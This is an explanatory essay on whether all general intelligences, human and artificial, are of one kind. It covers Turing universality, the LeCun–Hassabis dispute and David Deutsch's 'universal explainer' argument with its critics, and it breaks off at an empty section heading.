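# Is general intelligence one kind or many? What universal computation does and does not show

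## The dispute, and what a universal computer is

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of subjects, including new ones. An AI system with that ability, usually at least as broad as a human's, is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People disagree about how wide the range has to be and whether all generally intelligent systems, human or artificial, have the same kind of general intelligence.

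Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory, so a phone and a warehouse full of servers can run the same programs and differ only in speed and memory. If minds resemble computers in this respect, a person and an AGI would also differ only in speed and memory. If they don't, one general intelligence may be able to do things that another never could.

### The exchange of December 2025

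In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public over a related question, whether human intelligence is general at all. Yann LeCun, who had won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) and was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode of 15 December. The Decoder reported the remark in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People think of themselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion".

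LeCun had held this view for some time. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" on the same grounds. He gave his reasons more fully in an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). He argued that evolution gave people only the abilities that helped the species survive. He added that no system could be completely general, citing the no-free-lunch theorems from learning theory, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

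His favourite example is chess. He said on the podcast that "we suck" at it because the brain's working memory is small. A player who looks ahead has to consider every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on down a branching tree. If a position allows about thirty moves, two moves by each side lead to some 800,000 positions. A computer can store and search a tree of that size, but a person can't. In the interview, LeCun argued that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess.

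Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter used the second term in a technical sense in 2007, to mean success across all the environments that a computer could simulate. No finite being comes near that. Hassabis granted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense", the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He wrote that human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots) are "approximate Turing Machines".

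Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player in history, may not play perfectly, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis thought it remarkable that a brain that had evolved for hunting and gathering could play as well as he does.

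LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that real, finite minds specialise and that Carlsen falls short of the best possible chess. They also agree that machines can match people. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI, though later that year, according to The Decoder, he thought it possible within five years.

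LeCun and Hassabis differ over which facts about a mind should count. LeCun's chess example concerns how well people play with the brains they have. Hassabis's concerns what people can invent without being set the task, where the $30 gadget can't compete. Losing to a gadget doesn't show that there is anything a person could never learn, and inventing chess doesn't show that a person could learn everything computable. LeCun later replied, in a paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), that the Turing-machine comparison misses the point even if it is true.

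### Turing machines

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing wanted to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of formal logic is provable. He first had to define a mechanical procedure exactly, and he did so by describing an imaginary machine.

A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states and has a finite table of rules. At each step it only applies the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule specifies which symbol to write there, whether to move the head one square left or right or leave it in place, and which state comes next.

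Here is a complete table for a machine that adds one to a binary number:

| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, and the machine starts in the state "seek" with its head on the leftmost digit. The head moves right past the four digits to the blank after them, then moves back one square as the machine switches to "carry". The machine changes the 1 there to 0, moves left, changes the next 1 to 0, moves left again, changes the 0 there to 1 and stops. After eight steps the tape holds 1100, or twelve. The last rule is for numbers made up entirely of 1s, such as 111, which becomes 1000 because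 the carry moves past the left end of the number onto a blank.

The six rules work for a number of any length, provided the tape is long enough. On a tape of ten squares, the same rules would fail on long numbers only because the tape would run out. Every claim about what a machine can compute "in principle" depends on distinguishing the procedure, which is finite, from the room to carry it out, which is assumed to be unlimited.

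### The universal machine

The adding machine does one job, but Turing went on to describe a single machine that can do the job of every other. A rule table is a finite list, so anyone can write it as a string of symbols, and Turing turned each table into a whole number. Swizec Teller, in a guide to the paper, points out that this matters because one machine can then take another as its input. If the adding machine's states are numbered 1 and 2, the rule "in carry, on a 1, write 0, move left, stay in carry" becomes 2 1 0 L 2. Six such strings describe the whole machine.

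The universal machine starts with a description of this sort on its tape, next to the described machine's input. It also records the state that machine would be in and marks the position of its head. It then repeatedly reads the recorded state and the marked symbol, finds the matching rule in the description, and applies it by changing the symbol, moving the mark and updating the recorded state. If the described machine would stop, the universal machine also stops, with the same answer on its tape. The universal machine's own table stays the same whichever machine it imitates. People now call the description on the tape a program.

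Computer scientists call any system that can do this Turing-complete, or universal. A system that can imitate one universal machine can also imitate everything that machine can, so it is universal too. Any two universal computers can therefore imitate each other and compute exactly the same functions, where a function is any fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, such as each number with that number plus one. In this exact sense, universal computers form one class. A universal computer can also be very simple. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published one with only four states and six symbols.

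A universal machine can't do everything. History of Information's *Alan Turing Publishes "On Computable Numbers"* describes how Turing used the computable numbers to arrive at uncomputable ones, which no definite rule can calculate. Roughly, the argument starts from a numbered list of all the machines that print an endless string of 0s and 1s. The next step is to take the first digit of the first machine's string, the second digit of the second's and so on, and swap every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. The new string differs from each string on the list in at least one place, so no machine prints it. No machine can carry out this whole procedure, because drawing up the list means sorting the machines that go on printing forever from those that get stuck, and no machine can do that sorting in every case. All universal computers have the same powers and share this limit.

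No physical object is universal in the strict sense either, because none has an endless tape. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so it has a finite, though enormous, number of possible states. People call it universal because adding storage would remove this limit without any change to its design. Hassabis makes the same allowance for the brain with the word "approximate".

### The clerk with pencil and paper

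The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that whatever can be calculated by following definite rules can be calculated by a Turing machine. Alonzo Church, an American logician, defined calculability in a way that looked quite unlike Turing's, but Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions were equivalent. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following definite rules" is an everyday notion with no mathematical definition. The case for it rests partly on such equivalences between separately developed definitions, and partly on Turing's analysis of what calculating involves.

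That analysis was about people. In 1936 a computer was someone who did sums for a living, and Turing compared "a man in the process of computing" to a machine with a finite number of conditions, on the grounds that human memory is limited. Later in the paper he described a clerk writing on squared paper. The clerk can tell only a finite number of symbols apart, take in only so many squares at a glance, and be in only a finite number of relevant states of mind. What the clerk does next depends only on the symbols in view and the present state of mind. The work can stop and resume later if a written note records where it stands. Breaking each step into simple enough operations gives a Turing machine, with the paper as its tape. Turing's conclusion, in the words of *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, covers anything that a human being could do "when carrying out a definite method".

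Hassabis can easily establish one point from this, that people can compute whatever a Turing machine can, given enough paper and patience. A person with pencil and paper can follow the six rules above, or any other rule table, including a universal machine's.

His claim goes further than that in two ways. Calling the brain a Turing machine, even an approximate one, implies that it can't do more than a Turing machine can. The clerk analysis doesn't establish this, because brains do much more than carry out definite methods. The conclusion requires a further premise about physics, that a computer could in principle simulate whatever goes on in a brain. Most AI researchers accept this premise, but some do not, the best known being the physicist Roger Penrose.

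The other gap is between learning rules and following them. Hassabis wrote that a general system can *learn* anything computable, but Turing's clerk has the rules from the start. Working out the right table of rules from examples is generally much harder than following a table somebody else has supplied. Turing's universal machine proves that a machine can follow the table for every computable function, but leaves open whether a machine can work out each table from examples.

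### Four senses of "same kind"

The comparison with computers runs together several things that "the same kind of mind" could mean. Four of them matter here.

- Two minds can compute the same functions. With unlimited time and memory, whatever output one could work out from an input, the other could too.
- They can understand the same things. Any idea or explanation that one could come to grasp, with unlimited time and memory, the other could also grasp.
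- They have the same ability profile, which is to say the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks under the limits of time and memory that they really face.
- They work by the same mechanism, and get to their answers through the same inner steps.

A mind's reach is the set of things it could compute or understand with unlimited time and memory. Reach therefore does not measure how much a mind can do by a given deadline.

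Two minds can compute the same functions and still have very different ability profiles. Take the $30 chess gadget and a patient clerk who has a printout of its program. The clerk can work through the program by hand and arrive at the same moves, so the clerk can compute anything the gadget can. But if the program needs a billion steps to choose a move, the clerk will take about thirty-two years at one step a second. Hassabis can therefore be right about what the clerk can compute in principle while LeCun is right about how well the clerk plays chess.

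The clerk also need not know that the symbols on the page have anything to do with chess, so computing seems to be separate from understanding. John Searle explored this difference in a 1980 thought experiment that used Chinese conversation instead of chess. Philosophers still disagree about whether the clerk, the rules and the paper together understand something that the clerk alone does not. Anyone who thinks understanding consists of the right sort of computation will want to merge the first two senses, but they need an argument for this that the mathematics of Turing machines doesn't provide.

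Two devices can perform equally well on a test and still differ in which problems they can solve. Suppose one device adds by carrying, as people do at school, while another only looks up answers in a stored list of the hundred million sums of two numbers below 10,000. If they answer equally fast, an examiner who sets problems with numbers of up to four digits will find no difference between them. But only the first can add five-digit numbers, and extra time won't help the second. Any finite set of test questions could miss a difference of this sort.

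The two adding devices also differ in mechanism, and people and language models may too. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If so, a person and a model could give the same answer to the same question through quite different internal mechanisms.

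The reverse can happen too. A chess program follows the same steps on a wristwatch as on a large server, but with ten seconds a move the server looks much further ahead and wins. The senses are still linked in one way, since two systems that follow exactly the same procedure with unlimited time and memory will compute the same functions.

Much of the dispute over AGI arises because people mean different things by the term. Hassabis is talking about computable functions and what a system could learn given unlimited resources. LeCun is talking about ability profiles. Joscha Bach, who took up AGI before companies did, is also talking about ability profiles when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet to learn what it knows. Agüera y Arcas cares about breadth, which he separates from level of performance. He considers the first large language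 models general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a case for judging machines as people judge one another, by behaviour and problem-solving, which makes the internal mechanism irrelevant. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the mechanism matters a good deal, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do.

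The physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest claim that all general intelligences are of one kind. He holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, and that any true AGI could do the same.

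## The argument that people and general AIs can understand the same things

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, calls people "universal explainers" in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A universal explainer can create and understand any explanation that anyone could understand. He uses "explanation" to mean an account of what is really going on and why, not just a rule that gives the right predictions. He thinks that intelligent aliens would be universal explainers too, and that neither they nor an AGI could have an idea that people were unable to understand.

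This is a claim about what minds can understand, but Deutsch supports a good deal of it with facts about what machines can compute.

### The argument in seven steps

Deutsch has made his case in the book, in the essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, in a later essay, Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *David Deutsch*. Put together, it goes like this:

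1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is a physical object, so thinking is a form of computation.
3. The brain is itself a universal computer, apart from its finite speed and memory.
4. Technology can raise a person's speed and memory to the level of any other being's.
5. No idea or feeling depends on a special kind of hardware. If one seemed to need a special part of the brain, a computer could do that part's work, and surgeons could connect it to a brain that lacked the part.
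6. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and any other thinking being must do it in the same way.
7. Nothing that anyone could explain lies beyond that method.

It follows that people and AGIs can understand the same things, and that these include everything anyone could understand.

Deutsch told Patel that the argument has a hardware half and a software half. Steps 1 to 4, the hardware half, imply that a brain can run any program if it has enough speed and memory. Deutsch's example of a task that could take a brain too long is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. With enough cities, a brain couldn't finish in the age of the universe. But he argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. How much the extra speed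 and memory would cost is a separate question.

For step 3 he relies on the same fact as Turing did with his clerk. In *David Deutsch*, a 2025 interview for a podcast by the AI company Sana, he pointed out that people can simulate a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so they must have at least that machine's power. He added that they can't have more, because no model of computation is more powerful.

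In step 5, which begins the software half of the argument, Deutsch says a device could do the job of any part of a brain. Each part affects the rest only through electrical signals and changes in the concentration of chemicals, so the device would only have to work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. This is his reply to the suggestions that aliens may have a piece of brain adapted to concepts that people lack, and that an AGI might never be able to love because love depends on some part of the human brain. Somebody born without that part would be able to love once the device was in place.

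Step 6 comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. Deutsch applies this even to imitation. Suppose a child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To make a fire later, with different wood in a different place, the child has to guess what each action was for and correct the guess, since most first guesses are wrong. Deutsch thinks scientists do the same when they invent a theory. On his reading, Popper's reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to brains, so it holds for anything that thinks.

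In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch defends step 7 with a dilemma. If something is too complicated for people because they think too slowly or forget too much, computers or pencil and paper will make up for that. If they can't understand it for some other reason, which no tool could remedy, then humans can never explain part of the world. Deutsch considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural. In the Sana interview, he compared it to believing that the top of Mount Olympus is out of reach because supernatural people live there.

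### From computing to explaining

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that because all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other, "human brains can think anything that AGIs can" once technology has evened out speed and memory. He must distinguish universal computation from universal explanation, because he also says that chess engines and language models are not AGIs, even though they run on hardware with exactly the same powers as a brain. On his view, then, universal hardware alone doesn't make a laptop or any other computer a universal explainer.

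Deutsch thinks the program makes the difference. He told Sana's interviewers that an AGI is a program and that the computer running it is like any other. The same goes for people, so a person is something like a program running on a brain. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the fact that a brain could run any program doesn't show that the program running on it now, the person, could come to understand anything. Similarly, a laptop can play chess, but the word processor on it can't, however much memory is added. Deutsch needs steps 6 and 7 to show that a person could understand anything, and the theory of computation doesn't cover those steps.

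Step 5 doesn't close the gap either. In principle an add-on device could give a person any ability, but it could do the same for an ape. Deutsch accepts this. He told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons, and guessed that its smaller memory would be no great obstacle. Yet he holds that apes as they are don't understand explanations at all. If a universal explainer were anything that could understand explanations after the right changes to its brain, apes would qualify. So he has to mean that people can come to understand anything by learning, with tools that add only speed and memory, which is a more interesting claim and much harder to prove.

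Half of the conclusion, that any AGI can understand whatever people can, is also true by definition. In the Oxford Martin School version of "Creative Blocks", Deutsch writes that a program which lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not count as an AGI. That leaves the question of whether an AGI might understand something that people never could.

### Whether a computer could do what a brain does

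John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, objected that people have always likened the mind to their latest machines, first steam engines and then telegraphs, and that the computer is one more metaphor. Deutsch replied in "Creative Blocks" that it isn't a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. His reply has some merit, since a computer can simulate both a steam engine and a telegraph, while a steam engine can't imitate a telegraph.

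How firmly it follows is disputed. In the full essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch wrote that universality "remained a guess until the 1980s, when I proved it". In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who think that AGI is impossible, call the principle a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Both descriptions are defensible. Deutsch showed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite system that obeys quantum theory, so his result covers brains only if quantum theory, or whatever replaces it, allows the same thing. He expects quantum theory to be replaced, and told Patel that "we know that quantum theory is false". Still, nobody has found anything in the brain that a computer couldn't simulate, so step 1 is a reasonable bet.

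Roger Penrose thinks that human understanding involves something no ordinary computer can do. He starts from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they can't merely be following those rules, and he suggests that undiscovered physics in the brain explains how they do it. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules of their own thinking. If Penrose is right, people and ordinary computers differ in kind, though a machine that used the same physics might be of the same kind as people. Deutsch mentions such physics in "Creative Blocks" but dismisses it as implausible. Ordinary quantum computation in the brain would not change what people can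 compute, because a quantum computer calculates the same functions as a Turing machine, some of them much faster.

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists. They accept that a computer could simulate a brain if it had the right equations and starting conditions, but they deny that anyone can ever obtain these. By their count, a human brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They also argue that a learning system couldn't learn the right model from data, because minds and their environments are non-ergodic. Roughly, this means that an average over many cases doesn't tell you how any one case will go over time.

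Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the idea with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, each player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100 and has one good round and one bad one is left with $90. Over many rounds, nearly everyone's money dwindles towards nothing while a lucky few pull the average up, so anyone who knew only the average would be wrong about almost every player. Landgrebe and Smith think that a system trained on records of past behaviour is just as poorly equipped to deal with what people will do next.

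This argument concludes that nobody will ever build an AGI. Deutsch's comparison is about what an AGI could understand if one existed, so the argument doesn't affect it. The argument also seems too strong, because an AGI wouldn't have to predict what a particular person will think, just as people can be intelligent without predicting each other's thoughts. And evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a program, unlike an organism, can only carry out a mathematical model, but a model of how to learn might be far simpler than a model of a whole brain. Deutsch expects something like this. He argues that because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, the recipe for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA.

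A different objection is that Turing's machine computes fixed functions. It receives an input, works on it and stops after producing an output, whereas a mind keeps taking in new information and changes course in response. The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in 1997 that this sort of interaction is more powerful than any algorithm. Landgrebe and Smith make a related point about the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. They note that the theorem covers only fixed functions over a bounded range of inputs, while real environments are open and keep changing.

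They are right about the theorem, but interaction doesn't separate minds from computers. A computer can take in new input while it runs, as every phone does, and one universal machine can imitate another step by step while both receive the same input. Interaction does mean that two copies of one program will end up with different knowledge if they receive different input. Deutsch writes that an AGI has no fixed standard of success for a given input, because it chooses its own goals, but he doesn't conclude that its behaviour is uncomputable. He allows that an AGI could be entirely deterministic, and says only that, without running it, nobody could prove what it will never think.

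### Carrying out a procedure and understanding it

In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say there would be two minds in one head, and only one of them would know Chinese.

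Deutsch is committed to something like the system reply, since he holds that an AGI is a program and not the machine that runs it. This lets him say that a machine could understand. But it also means that a person who worked through an AGI's program in a notebook would not understand what the AGI understood just by doing so. If anyone did, it would be the AGI in the notebook. The hardware half of the argument therefore guarantees that people could carry out every step of an AGI's thinking, given enough paper, but not that they could understand any of it.

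Deutsch himself gives examples of the difference. In the Sana interview, he said that he can go through Grover's algorithm, a method for quantum computers, line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it does. He also called adding 357 to 753 in one's head "mindless". He explained to Patel that people can also understand things that can't be computed. If the laws of physics included a function that no machine could evaluate, physicists couldn't make some predictions, but they could still write the function into their equations and study its properties.

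Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify and one of the Sana interviewers, asked whether such small brains could understand everything because everything reduces to something simple enough. Deutsch said it wasn't like that, and that pencil and paper or a computer solves the problem. That is often true. A mathematician who writes out a long proof can go back over each part, see what it contributes, and end up with the main idea in her head, where she can use it on other problems. But this works only if the proof divides into pieces that she can take in and connect. If an explanation didn't divide in this way, she could write it all down and still not understand it. An implant that enlarged her working memory might help, and step 4 allows for one. But whether she could then understand every explanation depends on what explanations are like, and the mathematics of universal computers doesn't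 cover that.

### Ideas that people might be unable to form

Some philosophers think there are ideas people can never have. In a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a concept of that property. Monkeys, for instance, seem to be closed to electrons. McGinn argued that people are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness. In his view, people know consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain, and they know the brain through the senses, which reveal nothing about consciousness. Scientists do invent concepts of things nobody can see, but McGinn thought they do so by extending what they have observed, and that no extension of what can be observed in a brain would lead to consciousness.

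Deutsch would presumably dispute that last step. He thinks people guess theories and then look for faults in them, rather than deriving them from observations, so a lack of suitable observations wouldn't prevent a new concept. Both sides can cite the curvature of space-time. McGinn could see it as an extension of the curved surfaces that everyone has seen, while Deutsch could see it as a guess that went far beyond them.

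Deutsch attributes a broader worry to the astronomer Martin Rees. People can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't, so perhaps extraterrestrials can understand things that people can't. According to Deutsch, Rees thinks the aliens' brains would have hardware adapted to the extra concepts, and step 5 is an answer to that. But the worry need not be about hardware. Aliens with the same sort of brain as people might still have ways of forming ideas that human minds lack.

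When Patel asked Deutsch what could prove his theory wrong, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He argues that every claim of a limit to understanding is a bad explanation, because one could make the same kind of claim about anything. For example, nobody can immediately disprove that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago, but that is no reason to believe it. Deutsch will accept a limit if somebody explains why it has to exist, as logicians have done for mathematical statements that nobody can prove or disprove.

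It is fair to ask McGinn for an explanation, and he gives one by saying which faculties people use to form concepts and why those faculties fall short in this case. He may be wrong, but he is not in the same position as someone who imagines robots. The comparison with the supernatural also seems unfair, since monkeys can't understand electrons and electrons aren't supernatural. Deutsch would answer that monkeys can't explain anything, and that a being which can explain some things can explain everything, an idea he calls the jump to universality. Without that idea, he has no good reply to the version of Rees's worry that leaves out hardware.

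McGinn's view is compatible with the claim that people and AGIs can understand the same things. If neither people nor any AGI can understand the basis of consciousness, they can still understand the same things, just not everything. They would fall into different classes only if an AGI could understand something that people could not, however long they worked at it.

### Differences between people

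If every healthy person is a universal explainer, why do people differ so much in what they come to understand? Patel cited a literacy survey in which, by his account, 21 to 24% of Americans couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could learn quantum computing.

Deutsch said yes. He granted that some people have brain damage that would need repair first, but said that if the figure is as high as 24%, the cause is definitely software. He gave the example of the podcaster Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it, though nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to emigrate, and they quickly learnt languages they had never wanted to speak. Learning quantum computing takes more than learning a language. Someone who thinks in terms of pride,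 manliness and fear, rather than logic, would first have to learn a good part of a civilisation. Deutsch thinks people who can't read a driving licence are in a similar position, as members of a different culture.

The inference from 24% fails because a defect can be that common. Short-sightedness is at least as common, and it is a fault in the eye. But the survey doesn't refute Deutsch either, because it recorded what people had learnt to do. A man who can't read a form at forty might have been able to read it easily if he had gone to a better school at ten.

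Twin studies are harder for Deutsch to explain. Patel said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and that this is about as close as one person's scores on two different days. He said that skull size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3. He asked why twins who grew up apart, sometimes in different countries, would turn out so alike if intelligence is a matter of culture and choice. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that such studies leave countless factors uncontrolled. For example, IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that treatment might depend, without the adults knowing it, on the child's appearance, which identical twins share.

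He offered this only as a possibility, to show that the correlation doesn't establish its cause. But it isn't a good explanation by his own standards. Nobody has said what the trait is, and Patel objected that researchers have failed to find it although parents supposedly respond to it reliably. Deutsch is less patient with such possibilities when other people raise them. In the Sana interview, he gave the example that we might all be the dream inside a giant cabbage, and said he had no way to judge between so many what-ifs.

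He could have given Patel a simpler answer. He accepts that genes can shape software as well as hardware, and that what people are born with can change. His theory also allows people to differ in speed and memory. Twins could then inherit similar speed, memory and starting software, and so get similar scores, while still being able to understand the same things as everybody else. IQ tests measure what people can do in an hour or two rather than what they could do with unlimited time. The same is true of the other mental tests that psychologists use to calculate the g factor, a single number that summarises how scores on all these tests rise and fall together.

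This protects the theory from the twin studies but makes it harder to test. Suppose somebody would need three hundred years to learn quantum computing. Deutsch would say they can understand it, Patel would say they can't, and no test of a living person could settle the disagreement. Even if people have universal reach, we can infer very little from that about what any of them will understand in a lifetime.

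### Why Deutsch excludes language models

In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch called ChatGPT the biggest thing that had happened technologically, but said that his view of AI and AGI was fundamentally "unchanged". In 2025 he told Sana's interviewers that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast. He said they are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI.

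One reason concerns goals. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that every advance in chess programs since Turing designed the first one in 1948 came from narrowing the search further to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could play chess too, but it could also decide mid-game to go for the most interesting move, invent a new game, or refuse to play. He concludes that the usual AI method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it can't produce an AGI.

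Söderström's other reason is that the models' output looks very much like human output, and he argued that the simplest explanation is that the models work as people do. Deutsch didn't agree that the output is alike. Much of what people do is applying knowledge they already have, and he doesn't count that as thinking in the sense that matters. He contrasted it with gardening, where gardeners have no fixed idea of what the garden should be and work that out as they work on it.

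This objection doesn't rule out every possible language model. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity and could say how it did so and why it chose the problem. Altman specified that it would still look like the output of a language model, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...*. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story" and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations.

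Deutsch thinks that language models haven't created explanations so far, and that nobody should expect training to change this. His opinion of their output in 2025 applies only to the models of that year. His argument about training is more general, but weaker than he makes it sound. By his own account, nobody understands, even in principle, what kind of program an AGI is, and he said the first sign of progress would be a theory rather than a machine. If nobody has that theory, it is hard to see how anyone can be sure which methods will never produce the program.

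Deutsch's own account of how the human mind evolved makes his position here harder to defend. He believes that creativity evolved because it helped people pick up their culture faithfully, not because it helped them innovate, since they hardly innovated at all for hundreds of thousands of years. On this account, a blind process that rewarded good imitation produced universal explainers by accident. Developers also train language models, at least at first, to imitate what people have written. If selection for imitation could produce explainers once, Deutsch needs to explain why it couldn't happen again.

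He may have one. In the Sana interview, Söderström suggested that early humans needed explanations because they had few examples to learn from, and that someone who understands what a behaviour is for can copy it after seeing it a few times. Deutsch said "exactly". A language model gets an enormous number of examples, so it may never have had to guess what anything was for. But this is a hypothesis about training that people can investigate, not a consequence of what universal explainers are.

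Windows Central questioned Altman's test on the grounds that a model could solve quantum gravity and still not master a wide range of other subjects. Deutsch can accept a single discovery as proof of general intelligence only because he thinks a system either has the full ability to create explanations or lacks it entirely.

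## Whether generality is all or nothing

Unlike skill at chess, universality doesn't come in degrees. A machine either can imitate every other machine or it can't. Deutsch and others think general intelligence is all or nothing in the same way. If they are right, and there is no higher level of generality, then every generally intelligent mind has the same reach.

### Weaker machines and the Turing machine

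Computer scientists compare machines by which sets of strings they can recognise. A machine recognises a set if it can read any string of symbols and correctly determine whether the string belongs to the set. A standard example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

The weakest machine in the usual comparison is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads a string once, from left to right, and may change state at each symbol. With two states, one for odd and one for even, it can check whether a string of any length has an even number of a's. But no finite automaton can recognise the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose one has five states and reads six strings, from a single a up to six a's, starting afresh each time. It has fewer states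 than there are strings, so two of the strings must leave it in the same state. Say these are the strings with two a's and six a's. The machine has no record of which one it read, so if two b's follow, it will give the same answer for aabb, which belongs to the set, as for aaaaaabb, which doesn't. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer strings.

A pushdown automaton also has a stack, where it can add or remove items only at the top. It adds an item for each a and removes one for each b. If the stack runs out exactly when the string does, the numbers match. The stack can grow without limit, so one machine can handle strings of every length. But it can't also check for an equal number of c's at the end, because the stack is empty by the time it has counted the b's.

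With a second stack, the machine can do everything a Turing machine can. One stack holds the tape contents to the left of the head, the other holds the rest, and moving the head means transferring a symbol between them. A third stack, several tapes or a two-dimensional tape may save time, but none of them allows the machine to recognise anything new. Mathematicians have defined stronger machines, for example by adding an "oracle" that reports whether any given program will ever stop, but nobody has described an oracle that gets its answers by following definite rules.

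For the comparison to work, minds would have to resemble machines in two ways. First, some differences between minds would have to be impossible to remove by adding more of what a mind already has, just as adding states to a finite automaton doesn't turn it into a pushdown automaton. Second, there would have to be a top level that human minds have reached.

Deutsch collected other thresholds in *The Beginning of Infinity* under the name "the jump to universality". The largest ordinary Roman numeral is M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes either a thousand M's or a new symbol, and any fixed set of new symbols eventually proves too small as well. In our system, a digit's value depends on its place, so ten digits are enough for every whole number. Writing made a similar jump with the alphabet. A script with one picture per word needs another picture for each new word, while an alphabet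 can spell new words with the letters it already has. Deutsch argues that people often made such changes for a narrow purpose and got universality as a by-product.

Numerals are a weaker example than Turing machines, though, because a long enough row of tally marks can also represent any whole number. Place value made large numbers much easier to write, since a million takes seven digits instead of a million marks, but it didn't make any new number expressible.

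### Ruthenis's argument

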